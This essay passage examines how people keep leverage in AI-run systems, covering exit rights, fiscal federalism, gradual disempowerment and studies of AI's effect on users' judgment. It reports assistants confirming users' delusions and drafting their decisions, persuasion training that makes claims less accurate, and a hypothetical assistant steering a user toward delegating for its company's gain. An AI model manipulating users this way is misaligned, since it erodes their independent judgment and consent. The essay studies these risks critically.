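The portability right also applies only when a company processes the data under a contract or with consent. It would not cover data that a company processed on the basis of "legitimate interest", which EU governments want to allow for AI.

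Two newer EU laws go further, but neither fits a personal assistant well:

- The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to offer free, continuous, real-time transfers of users' data. It can cover virtual assistants, but only after the European Commission designates a company's assistant, and by the end of 2025 the Commission had designated none.
- The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes cloud providers help customers switch and bans switching charges from January 2027. It may cover some AI services, but its drafters mainly had business computing in mind.

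The Platform Work Directive lets workers take their ratings and reviews to another platform, at least in countries that have written it into national law, but it does not require the new platform to give those ratings any weight.

Companies that want new customers have their own reasons to make switching easy. Anthropic, for example, gives people a prompt to paste into their old assistant, which then lists what it remembers about them. This takes minutes, but users have to trust their old assistant to give a complete list.

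Few people may switch even when switching is easy. Since 2013 most British banks have offered a free service that moves an account and its regular payments within seven working days. In 2016 the competition authority found that only about 3 percent of customers changed banks in a year. Some of those who stayed were no doubt content, but others may not have known what they could gain by switching. Tiebout's theory assumes that people do know this.

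### Reaching a human or staying offline

A few laws let people avoid an automated service without giving up what it provides. Since June 2026, EU consumers who buy financial services online have had a right to human help before they sign, if the seller uses tools such as chatbots. A Spanish law passed in December 2025 lets customers of large companies and essential services ask for a human operator. Companies have until late December 2026 to comply, so it is too early to judge the results.

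The Swiss canton of Geneva has gone furthest in principle. In 2023, 94 percent of its voters approved a constitutional right to "digital integrity", which includes a right to a life offline. The canton's authorities must respect it, but such a general right does not specify which service counters will stay open or how long the wait may be.

Danish authorities have sent official mail electronically since 2014, except to people who get an exemption. Roughly one person in twenty has one, and most of them are old. The offline service may matter a great deal to them, and it gives everyone else an alternative if the digital service fails or treats them badly. A government that judged the offline service only by its number of users would probably close it as a waste of money before an emergency showed why others needed it.

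None of these laws lets people escape AI that others use on them. Ines can refuse to have an assistant, but if her landlord uses software to rank tenants, it will rank her too.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

One person's departure from a large collective usually goes unnoticed, whereas Quebec's departure would hurt the rest of Canada because Quebec has more than a fifth of the country's people. Suppose a center earns 100 a year from each of a million members and then finds a way to take 5 more from each. If one member leaves in protest, the center loses 100 and still gains almost 5 million. About 47,600 people, nearly one in twenty, would have to leave before the change stopped paying.

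The center can also keep them from reaching that number by buying off those most likely to leave. The members with the worst alternatives then keep paying without their most effective allies, much as the Nigerian railway's remaining customers did.

Large numbers of users have left an AI company at once. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to provide AI to the Pentagon for classified work, and a boycott spread online. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that on February 28 Americans deleted the ChatGPT app nearly four times as often as the day before. Within days, OpenAI announced changes to the contract to restrict surveillance of Americans. Chief executive Sam Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The company's staff and outside critics had objected too, so nobody can say how much the boycott contributed to the changes. The users also had good alternatives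 and, in most cases, little to lose by switching.

People are harder to organize when their reason for leaving is less dramatic. In 2012 the consumer association Which? arranged a group switch of energy supplier, and more than 280,000 British households signed up. Most of them never switched, even though the group had negotiated a cheaper price. With conditional pledges, nobody would have to leave first, but people would still have to follow through. A union or city that held its members' contracts could move them all together, but that would include those who wanted to stay, as happens when a province secedes.

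Even when many people leave a system, those who run it may find a way to carry on without them. In *When the Levee Breaks* (2014), Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu studied the aftermath of the 1927 Mississippi flood. Many Black workers left the flooded counties and did not return. Landowners there had relied on their cheap labor, and they turned to machinery sooner than landowners elsewhere. The workers who left escaped a harsh system, but their departure gave landowners a reason to reduce their need for workers.

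### Alternatives that run on the same model

Exit also loses much of its value if every alternative makes the same decisions. Suppose five insurers each wrongly refuse 20 percent of applicants. If their systems make mistakes independently, all five will refuse only about 3 applicants in 10,000. If all five rely on the same model and treat its answer as final, they will refuse the same 2,000, and switching insurers won't help those applicants.

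If five insurers use the same AI model, people who switch between them could still choose a lower price, better privacy or a company that handles complaints well. But they could not escape the model's errors or its developer's decisions about what it may say. If the developer changed the model, it could change all five insurers' decisions at once. A market with dozens of AI assistants built on one model could therefore offer less choice than a federation of six states, because each state's legislature can decide differently from its neighbors.

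Customers can see how many companies offer AI systems, but usually not how many different models those companies use. Requiring companies to disclose the underlying model would at least let people know when they were switching to the same system under another name. Models that people can download and run themselves give them more independence, because the developer cannot alter or withdraw copies they already have. However, people who don't own computers that can run these models still depend on someone who does.

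## Independent resources: taxes, labor and computing power

People who own the computers that run their AI can turn down a developer's new terms, at least for a while. Similarly, a state that collects its own taxes can decline federal money offered in exchange for changing how it runs its schools, and still pay its teachers.

How freely a unit can refuse depends on how much it would lose and whether it could replace the loss. Suppose a state spends 100 a year, and the center threatens to withdraw a grant unless the state changes a policy. If the grant is 5, the state can economize or raise taxes slightly, but if it is 60, the state has to raise its own revenue from 40 to 100 or close some services, so it will probably give in.

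Weingast (2007), in *Second Generation Fiscal Federalism*, describes how Chinese provinces grew rich through market reforms in the 1980s. They then had enough money of their own to resist when the central government tried to change the fiscal rules that benefited them. They lost this advantage in 1994, when China changed how it divided taxes between the center and the provinces, and the center's share of government revenue rose from 22 percent to 56 percent in a year.

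### How a center buys authority

A center can gain control of a matter without gaining legal power over it, by collecting more money than its own work requires and offering the surplus to the units with conditions attached. Australia's federal parliament did this with four laws that received assent on the same day in June 1942.

Until then, the federal government and the states had both taxed income, and income tax supplied 63 percent of the states' tax revenue. The new laws raised the federal tax on the top part of high incomes to as much as 90 percent. They offered each state that stopped taxing income a yearly grant roughly equal to what its income tax had raised. Taxpayers had to pay their federal income tax before any state income tax. The federal government could also take over the states' tax staff, offices and records for the duration of the war.

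Suppose a resident used to pay 10 in tax to the state and 10 to the federal government, and now owes the federal government 20. If the state accepts the grant and drops its own tax, the resident still pays 20 and the state still receives 10. If the state refuses the grant and keeps its tax, the resident pays 30 for the same services, and part of that helps finance grants to other states. A state could legally refuse, but doing so would be unpopular with its voters.

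Four states sued, and the High Court of Australia upheld the laws in *South Australia v. The Commonwealth* (1942). Chief Justice John Latham wrote that "temptation is not compulsion". He reasoned that someone who accepts £1,000 to hit another person cannot claim that he had no choice. But Latham also saw that the federal government could make the states almost completely dependent by using the same method on other taxes. It could then set each grant according to how much it liked a state's policies, without writing down any conditions. He thought that voters and parliament would have to prevent this because no court could.

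The laws were supposed to expire soon after the war, but parliament made the system permanent in 1946. In *The State of Victoria v. The Commonwealth* (1957), the High Court of Australia unanimously upheld the conditional grants. It voted four to three to strike down the rule that taxpayers must pay the federal tax first. The states could now collect an income tax more easily, but the federal tax still left them little room. A 1978 federal law allowed them to add their own surcharge. None did, and parliament repealed the law in 1989.

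The states may also have declined because the grant system lets state politicians spend money without having to ask voters for it. A unit can therefore come to prefer depending on the center, even though this gives the center more influence. Federal payments have made up nearly half of the Australian states' revenue in recent years.

### The American limit on pressure

American courts have tried to define when a financial offer becomes compulsion. Teaching American History's *South Dakota v. Dole* describes a 1984 law that withheld part of a state's federal highway money if it let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued and lost in 1987. The Supreme Court held that Congress may not go so far that "pressure turns into compulsion", but that this law, which put 5 percent of the state's highway funds at risk, did not go that far. According to the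 Center for the Study of Federalism's *South Dakota v. Dole*, the Court did not suggest what percentage would be too much. Within a year or so, every state had a drinking age of 21.

In *NFIB v. Sebelius*, the US Supreme Court (2012) considered a much larger threat. A new health care law required states to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance program for poor people, to adults with incomes up to 133 percent of the federal poverty level, including childless adults, whom many states had not covered at all. A state that refused could lose its existing Medicaid money as well as the new funds. Earlier cases had involved modest sums, but Medicaid money made up over 10 percent of an average state's budget, according to Teaching American History's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*. The Court called the threat "a gun to the head", as quoted by the UNC School of Government.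 After the ruling, states could refuse the expansion and keep their existing funds.

The ruling left the federal government a lot of room to pressure states. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) notes that the chief justice drew no line below 10 percent and that few other federal programs come near Medicaid in size. So the ruling might have little effect on other grants.

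*Coercion, Conditions, and Commandeering* objects that the idea of coercion doesn't explain what attracts states to federal money. Some of the states that had sued began to seek the expansion funds soon after the threat was gone. The federal government pays 90 percent of the cost, and residents of a state that stays out still pay federal taxes that help fund the expansion in other states. By 2025, forty states had joined. A court can stop a center from threatening to withdraw money that units already depend on, but the center can still make them dependent by offering good enough terms.

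### Fiscal rules that protect units

Weingast lists five conditions under which a federation gives its member states an incentive to grow their economies. He wants to explain prosperity, but most of the conditions also protect the states' autonomy.

| Condition | What it requires | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Levels of government, each with a defined scope | There is no federation |
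| Subnational autonomy | States regulate their own economies and provide local services | States cannot adapt policies to local needs |
| Common market | Goods, workers and capital move freely | States can exploit people and firms that cannot leave |
| Hard budget constraint | States bear the cost of their own decisions, without bailouts | States overspend and expect a rescue |
| Institutionalized authority | The center cannot change the division of powers alone | The center can threaten states that seek independence |

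China's provinces met most of these conditions in the 1980s, but Weingast doubted whether they met the last one. The 1994 tax reform shows why that condition matters, since a unit's own revenue protects it only if the center cannot take over the tax.

Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, or PRI, which governed the country for most of the twentieth century, used its discretion over public money to punish places that elected the opposition. In the 1980s the average local government got more than 80 percent of its revenue from higher levels of government. When Ciudad Juárez and Chihuahua elected the opposition in 1983, they lost about half their budgets. A later study of 1,800 municipalities found that those supporting the opposition received a quarter less on average. Weingast calls this strategy "tragic brilliance" because, even with a free vote, people who wanted to replace the PRI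 had to vote for it to keep their water and roads.

Grants can also discourage a unit from building its own resources. In Russia in the 1990s, for each extra ruble a city raised, the regional government cut its transfers to the city by 90 kopecks. Chinese provinces, by contrast, kept an average of 89 percent of additional revenue between 1981 and 1992. Weingast proposes a scheme that avoids the problem. Suppose a province raises 11 billion and the center lets it keep a quarter, or 2.75 billion. The center could instead let it keep 20 percent of the first 10 billion and 75 percent of everything above that. The province would still get 2.75 billion but would keep three quarters of any further growth instead of one quarter.

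### Why states and firms have needed people

Most people must sell their work to live, so it is their closest equivalent to a government's tax base. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that work has also protected people collectively. People influence institutions openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. States and firms also serve people because they depend on people's labor, taxes and cooperation. If AI can replace people in these roles, both kinds of influence weaken, even if every AI system does what its operators ask.

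Firms need people as workers and as customers. Wages and other payments for labor have made up around 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. If AI does the work, most people lose the income that lets them influence what firms produce. Students and employers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes people easier to replace. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss, in which people are comfortable but direct little of the economy, from an absolute one, in which people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

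States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and enforce the law. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. A government with automated police also loses people who might refuse an order. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German security forces let about 70,000 demonstrators march, although many people had feared a massacre. If machines had replaced those forces, far fewer people would have decided whether to let the march go ahead.

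Because cultures have needed people to pass them on, ideas that severely harmed the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities, which limited the damage they could do. AI systems can create and spread ideas without people, so this limit may weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible result to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever but who have little influence within the states around them.

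These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and friendlier laws then help them grow. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. Government support for people who have lost their jobs protects them from the market, but it leaves them dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes or labor.

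Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process. They argue from incentives but don't measure how strong those incentives are. Evidence from oil can partly test their argument.

### Evidence from oil states

Some governments rely mainly on oil income and collect little tax from their citizens. Political scientists call these rentier states. If governments respect people because they need tax revenue, rentier states should be less democratic than others.

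In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other factors. Gulf monarchies show how oil money can buy loyalty. When protests spread through the Arab world in early 2011, Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, more than $3,000, and free basic foods for over a year.

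Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) dispute that oil causes authoritarianism. Oil-rich countries may have been authoritarian for other reasons, so Haber and Menaldo followed countries over long periods, in some cases from before they produced any oil. Countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and in many of the tests they became slightly more democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the data and replied that the harm began only in the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments nationalized their oil industries. The income then went to rulers, and oil made a transition to democracy less likely.

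The dispute is not settled, but Andersen and Ross's explanation fits the theory well because, in their account, control of the money mattered rather than the presence of oil. It also fits Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found its large oil fields in 1969 and has remained one. An established democracy therefore has a better chance of surviving a large inflow of AI income than a new collective with weak rules and one powerful operator.

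Qatar complicates the theory. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of its population and do most of the work, but they have far fewer rights than citizens, whose labor the economy needs much less. Qatari citizens have little political power, yet the state provides for them generously. So being needed does not guarantee good treatment for workers who are easy to replace, and people can live well for a long time without being needed.

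Oil is also a milder test than advanced AI because it replaces citizens' taxes but not their labor. Rulers funded by oil still need people to drill, teach, keep records and guard the palace, whereas advanced AI could replace people in many roles at once.

### Can votes and property outlast the need for labor?

One objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that institutions were never especially well aligned with people's interests. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied 1,779 American policy questions and found that the views of average citizens had almost no effect on the outcome after controlling for those of rich people and interest groups. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) showed that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90 percent of the same questions, and that when they disagreed, the rich got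 their way only 53 percent of the time.

Needing people's labor can also be a reason to coerce them. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 because it was losing too many workers, and American slaveholders needed the labor of the people they enslaved. Labor gives people leverage mainly when they are free to withhold it, so their leverage depends on laws and organizations as well as demand for their work.

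Others reply that people could keep their influence through votes. Pensioners have left the workforce, and politicians still court them. In 2024 the British government took a winter heating payment away from about ten million pensioners. After an angry reaction and poor local election results, it restored the payment to most of them in 2025. But pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old themselves and who pay the taxes. No one yet knows whether votes would protect a population in which hardly anyone works.

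Property might last too. Retired people already live on savings and rents without working. Kulveit and colleagues cite a counterexample from the writer Beren Millidge. English landowners were very powerful at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs, whose wealth grew faster. Many landowners stayed rich, however, so the example is better evidence that owners can lose influence than that they will become poor.

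Economic growth would also make it cheaper to support everyone. If that support takes 30 percent of an economy's output and output then grows tenfold, the same standard of living takes 3 percent. A center with only slight goodwill toward its members might pay that much. The members would be comfortable, but they would have no way to make the center keep supporting them.

### Giving people a resource of their own

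If work stops giving people leverage, they could own part of what replaces it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) that large American companies pay a yearly tax, in shares, worth 2.5 percent of their market value. A fund would distribute shares and money to all adult citizens.

Russia tried something similar with its state companies. From 1992 it gave each citizen a voucher to exchange for shares. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, or put them in investment funds that failed, and a small group of owners ended up with the most valuable companies. A rule against selling would have prevented some of this, but it would also have stopped people from using their property as they wished. A compromise would be to let people spend the dividends but not sell the shares.

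It is usually easier to give people income through shares than to give them control. If a million members of a collective equally split 40 percent of the company that runs its AI, and one investor holds the other 60 percent, the investor can outvote all of them. The members would need a guaranteed share of the votes or a veto over changes to their own rights, and they would need to be organized enough to use it.

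In 2024 Altman suggested instead giving each person a share of a future model's computing capacity, which they could use, sell or donate. Suppose a collective has 10 million units of computing power and gives one unit to each of its million members, who together hold a tenth of the total. If capacity grows a hundredfold and the allotment stays the same, their share falls to a thousandth. Allotting a fixed percentage of capacity would keep their share constant. In either case, members would still depend on the operator of the data center, who could slow the service, read what they do with it or cut them off.

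The central operator can't control an AI system that people run on their own hardware. Such a system could keep its owner's records, check the operator's claims and continue working during a dispute. But it would earn its owner little if the operator's larger systems did the same work more cheaply. Equipment also wears out, and the owner has to buy electricity and replacement chips from others.

Groups could run their own computers better than individuals could. A housing cooperative or a union could buy shared machines, hire someone to maintain them and keep a reserve for repairs. Its members would then depend on the group instead of the center, which helps only if they have a real say in the group's decisions.

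### When the center pays the income

A basic income, paid to everyone regardless of work, would leave people free to turn down a bad job. It would strengthen their position with employers but make them more dependent on whoever pays it. American judges objected when the federal government threatened to withhold over 10 percent of a state's budget, and the payer of a basic income would control the whole budget of a person with no other income.

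The payer can add conditions later. The Medicaid expansion, a conditional grant to the states, began without a work requirement for individuals. Under a 2025 federal law, most adults covered by the expansion will have to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month to keep their insurance. States must start enforcing this by January 2027 unless they get an extension.

A payer can also attach unwritten conditions to payments, as the PRI did with Mexican cities. In 2004 Venezuela's government circulated a list of several million people who had signed petitions to remove President Hugo Chávez. Chang-Tai Hsieh, Edward Miguel and colleagues (2011) matched the list with household surveys and found that the signers' earnings fell by about 5 percent afterward. An AI system that handled everyone's payments could punish people more precisely, for example by repeatedly checking the claims of those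 who complained.

Paying everyone the same amount removes most of a government's discretion over individual payments. Alaska has done so since 1982, using earnings from a fund built on its oil revenue. Residents don't have to work or support the governor to qualify, and the state cannot cut one person's dividend without cutting everyone's. But in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help close a budget gap. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend depends on an annual decision by the legislature, which meant Alaskans had no secure right to a payment they had received for over thirty years.

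A collective could give its members a more secure right by keeping the money in a fund that the center cannot spend, run by trustees the members elect, and by setting the formula in rules that the center cannot change alone. This would apply Weingast's condition of institutionalized authority to individuals. His point about growth also applies, because if the fund reduced a person's payment by 90 cents for every extra dollar they earned, people would have as little reason to raise their own income as the Russian cities had.

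## Independent judgement: can people still form their own view?

A secure income lets people refuse the center's terms, but to refuse, object, vote or leave, they first have to notice that the terms have become worse and know what they would prefer. A member state has its own officials and newspapers to help it do this and sometimes, as in Quebec, a strong identity. A person has mainly their own judgment and the people around them, and in a human-AI collective both may depend on the system that the person needs to judge.

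*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that procedures for contesting AI decisions assume an ability that people lose through disuse. In the paper's simulation, such procedures only delay the point of no return, from 15–20 years to 25–35 years. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not a forecast. Usage records and experiments are better evidence of how AI affects people's judgment.

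### What people ask Claude to decide

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic. The paper defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered.

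A transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. An AI model rated this potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. It gave a severe rating for distortion of reality, as when the assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot, to 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe ratings for users handing over their moral judgments or personal decisions were even rarer. But for an assistant with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 percent would be 76,000.

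The rates varied a lot by subject. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, appeared to send them unchanged and came back for more.

The researchers found fewer signs of actual harm. Users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. Some sent messages that Claude had drafted and then complained that "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

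The AI ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 percent of the time. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would fail it only on severe cases, so the results are more useful as orders of magnitude than as exact rates. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to changes in Claude, in its users, or in the kind of people who leave ratings.

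Most of these users asked Claude for verdicts and scripts and rarely pushed back. A rule against encroachment by the center would not help them, because they gave their decisions away voluntarily.

### Accepting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how readily people adopt an AI system's mistakes, using problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example of such a problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

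In the first of three experiments, with 359 participants, people without AI solved 45.8 percent of the problems. The others could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others. This group solved 71.0 percent of the problems when the chatbot was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8 percent of the time.

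The last figure makes the harm look larger than it was. Participants consulted the chatbot on only 53 percent of the problems it got wrong, and many would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The drop from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm. Even with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time, people solved about 51 percent of the problems overall, more than those who worked alone. If people used another chatbot the same way, access to it would help on average as long as the chatbot was right more than 36 percent of the time. Current assistants do better than that on most everyday questions. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) acknowledges that deferring to AI can be entirely rational when the AI is more accurate than people.

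Deferring to an assistant is more dangerous when its owner has a stake in the answer. An assistant that is nearly always right about taxes and travel earns trust, and its owner could exploit that trust when users ask whether the new terms of membership are fair. Those users might feel no doubt. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, and their confidence did not fall significantly when it happened to give them more wrong answers.

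AI also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small details in films, such as the color of an animated turtle, because the AI model they used nearly always got these wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44 percent of the time, and people with access to it 3 percent. When no money was at stake, those with AI answered correctly 9 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for those without. Some must therefore have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. The effect was about as strong when the advice appeared unrequested.

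Because the researchers chose questions that the model could not answer, the results do not show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. They also found that people relied on AI less when mistakes cost them money. When people could win or lose 10 cents on each question, those with AI declined to answer 8 percent of the time, up from 2 percent, but those without it declined 41 percent of the time. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20 to 42 percent. People can evidently still judge for themselves when they have a reason to, but everyday decisions rarely come with immediate feedback. For example, someone who chooses between two jobs on an assistant's advice never finds out how the other job would have gone.

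### Changing people's minds

People in those experiments mostly lacked an answer and accepted one, but AI can also change opinions that people already hold. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with 19 language models about political issues. Around 40 percent of the persuasive effect remained a month later. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 percent more so. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

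Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference in that study, but it mattered in an experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025). In the experiment, 900 people debated either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64 percent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Neither study tested an assistant with years of information about its user.

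The same ability can correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) asked more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4, which offered evidence against it. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later. A collective that banned all persuasion by AI would lose this benefit. It could instead bar the assistant's operator from training or instructing it to win support for the operator's own proposals. Members cannot see how a company trained its model, so they would need outside testers to enforce such a rule.

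### Skills after the AI is gone

People can stop following an assistant's advice unless they have lost the ability to do without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen participants a chatbot that supplied correct answers to practice problems. Partway through a session of about 15 minutes, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems.

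| Experiment | People analyzed | Final problems solved by people who never had AI | Final problems solved by people who had just lost AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 74% | 57% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 77% | 71% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 89% | 76% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion by copying from the chatbot. When a pretest removed this bias, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

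How people used the chatbot also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use it, so the more diligent ones may have asked for hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where people's later skill depended more on how much they had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had requested help. *Brainrot* (2026) describes Shen and Tamkin's experiment with 52 novice software engineers, in which those with AI understood the code less well, especially if they had used it passively.

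None of this establishes a lasting loss. Liu and colleagues tested people minutes after taking the chatbot away and did not pay them for correct answers, so some may have been less motivated rather than less able. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes mixed results from other research. In one study, people's accuracy on new items, measured just after they used AI, fell over several weeks, while another detected neither a loss of skill nor any learning.

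The best-known evidence from regular work comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. In the three months afterward, they found one in 22.4 percent of those they did without AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections, including that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection and that some related measures, such as the number of adenomas per colonoscopy, did not fall significantly.

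*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. The inexperienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimeters in 31.9 percent of colonoscopies before they had AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent after they stopped using it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rates before and after using AI were about the same. The experienced doctors' rate fell only slightly, from 28.3 percent before to 27.2 percent afterward. But the margin of error allows for a drop to about 23 percent, so the study cannot rule out a loss like the one in Poland.

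The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. A tightly integrated collective would be more like the Polish clinics, because it would rarely switch its AI off.

AI can improve people's work and even teach them. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial with 795 patients, in which doctors using AI found adenomas in 59.1 percent of patients, compared with 46.6 percent without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

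Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer service workers whose employer introduced AI suggestions. The workers resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. When the system broke down, those who had used it still did better than before, so they had apparently learned from it.

The design of an AI assistant can affect how much people learn. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students different kinds of help with their math practice. On a later exam without AI, students who had practiced with an ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practiced without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints written with teachers' help scored about the same as those who had practiced without AI.

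Some skills protect a person's agency, such as reading a contract, comparing offers and noticing when an explanation makes no sense. A person can forget others, such as how to work with fractions, and still be free. A collective could have members practice the protective skills without AI a few times a year, much as airline pilots practice for engine failures. The exercises would take time and produce worse results than the AI would, so members would probably have to agree to them before feeling any need for them.

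### What developers promise

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant must never steer users to pursue its own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts or emphasizing them selectively. It should also avoid flattery and language that encourages emotional reliance.

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, to offer balanced perspectives and to encourage independent thinking. Anthropic accepts people relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to program. Companies that build products on Claude may restrict what it does but may not direct it to manipulate users against their own interests.

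The center makes these commitments about its own conduct. The developer wrote them and can change them, and they affect users only to the extent that training succeeds.

HumanAgencyBench, a set of tests by Benjamin Sturgeon, Daniel Samuelson and colleagues (2025), measures how well models' behaviour supports human agency in six ways: asking clarifying questions, avoiding the manipulation of users' values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. Language models write the users' messages and grade the replies. The researchers found low to moderate support overall, and more capable models were not consistently better. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding the manipulation of users' values.

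That split is a reason to look at an assistant's worst score as well as its average, because asking good questions does not make up for manipulating someone's values. The tests use simulated requests, so they cannot detect influence that builds up over months with a real person. A language model that grades replies may also share the faults of the models it grades. Developers have since replaced the models tested.

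The way developers train assistants may weaken such promises. They often use a preference model, which predicts which replies people will like. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each and had a preference model pick the best. Anthropic had trained this model to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, but its choices were about as disempowering as replies picked at random. Users' own ratings would be a worse guide, because users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to others. A developer that trained its assistant only to please users could therefore weaken their judgment without intending to.

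### When the system has shaped what a person wants

Users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had come to hold false beliefs, and most of them continued to hold those beliefs. People's approval, the usual evidence that their agency has been respected, can therefore be unreliable.

Suppose the company behind Ines's assistant earns more when she delegates more. For two years the assistant lists "let me handle it" first and congratulates her on the time she saves. She comes to prefer delegating, and when the company offers to take over her finances, she sincerely agrees. Her consent cannot show that the company respected her agency, because the company helped produce that consent. But parents, teachers and friends also shape what people want, and if all such influence were incompatible with agency, nobody would have preferences of their own.

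One test for acceptable influence is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. The philosopher John Christman adds that people should be able to accept a desire after learning how they acquired it. If Ines found out about the company's incentive and still preferred to delegate, her preference would pass. Anthropic applies a similar standard to reliance. But the assistant may also have influenced the values Ines reflects with, and she may ask it to help her reflect. She could judge better with a record of how it had presented her options, some time without it, and advice from a friend who uses a different system.

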